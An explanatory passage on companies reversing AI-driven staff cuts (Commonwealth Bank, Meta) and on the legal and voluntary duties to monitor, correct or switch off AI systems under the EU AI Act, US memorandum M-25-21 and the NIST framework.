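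In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer calls. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised and admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs. It kept the bot, so the case is evidence of a staffing mistake but not of the bot's error rate.

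Meta's reversal was also about staffing. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) describes a plan for AI agents to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. On 19 May, the night before the first round of layoffs, Meta cancelled planning for a second round in November. The first round still cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of the company's staff.

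In *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, Stan (2026) attributes the plan's reversal to technology that fell short of expectations. Reuters, whose investigation the article relies on, could not determine the reason and also reported an employee revolt and investor doubts. Meta says it never expected to carry out every scenario it considered.

Meta's internal figures still suggest why the plan was risky. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reports that code changes rose by 220% in a year, while changes that gave users new or better features rose by only 36%. Serious technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and the time employees spent on them rose by 70%. On average, each feature therefore took more than twice as many code changes as before, and each incident took about a fifth more time. These figures don't prove that the agents caused the incidents, but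 a company has a weak case for removing the people who fix failures when it is spending more time on those failures.

### Legal duties to stop

The European Union's AI Act can require organisations to correct a system or stop using it, but only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 20 requires providers, the companies that supply a system, to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, if they have reason to think it breaks the Act. Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to monitor it. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

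Neither duty applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for listed uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Refund decisions are not on the list, so the invented shop would probably have neither duty even then. It would still be liable for its agent's promises under ordinary law, as Air Canada was.

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight. Agencies had a year to adopt them and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless they grant a waiver. The memorandum doesn't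 bind private companies.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework asks organisations to decide in advance who is responsible for switching off a system whose results don't match its intended use, and to have a procedure for retiring systems without creating new risks. The shop could meet the first request by naming a person on each shift who can revoke the agent's access to the payment tool, and by making sure that person knows how.
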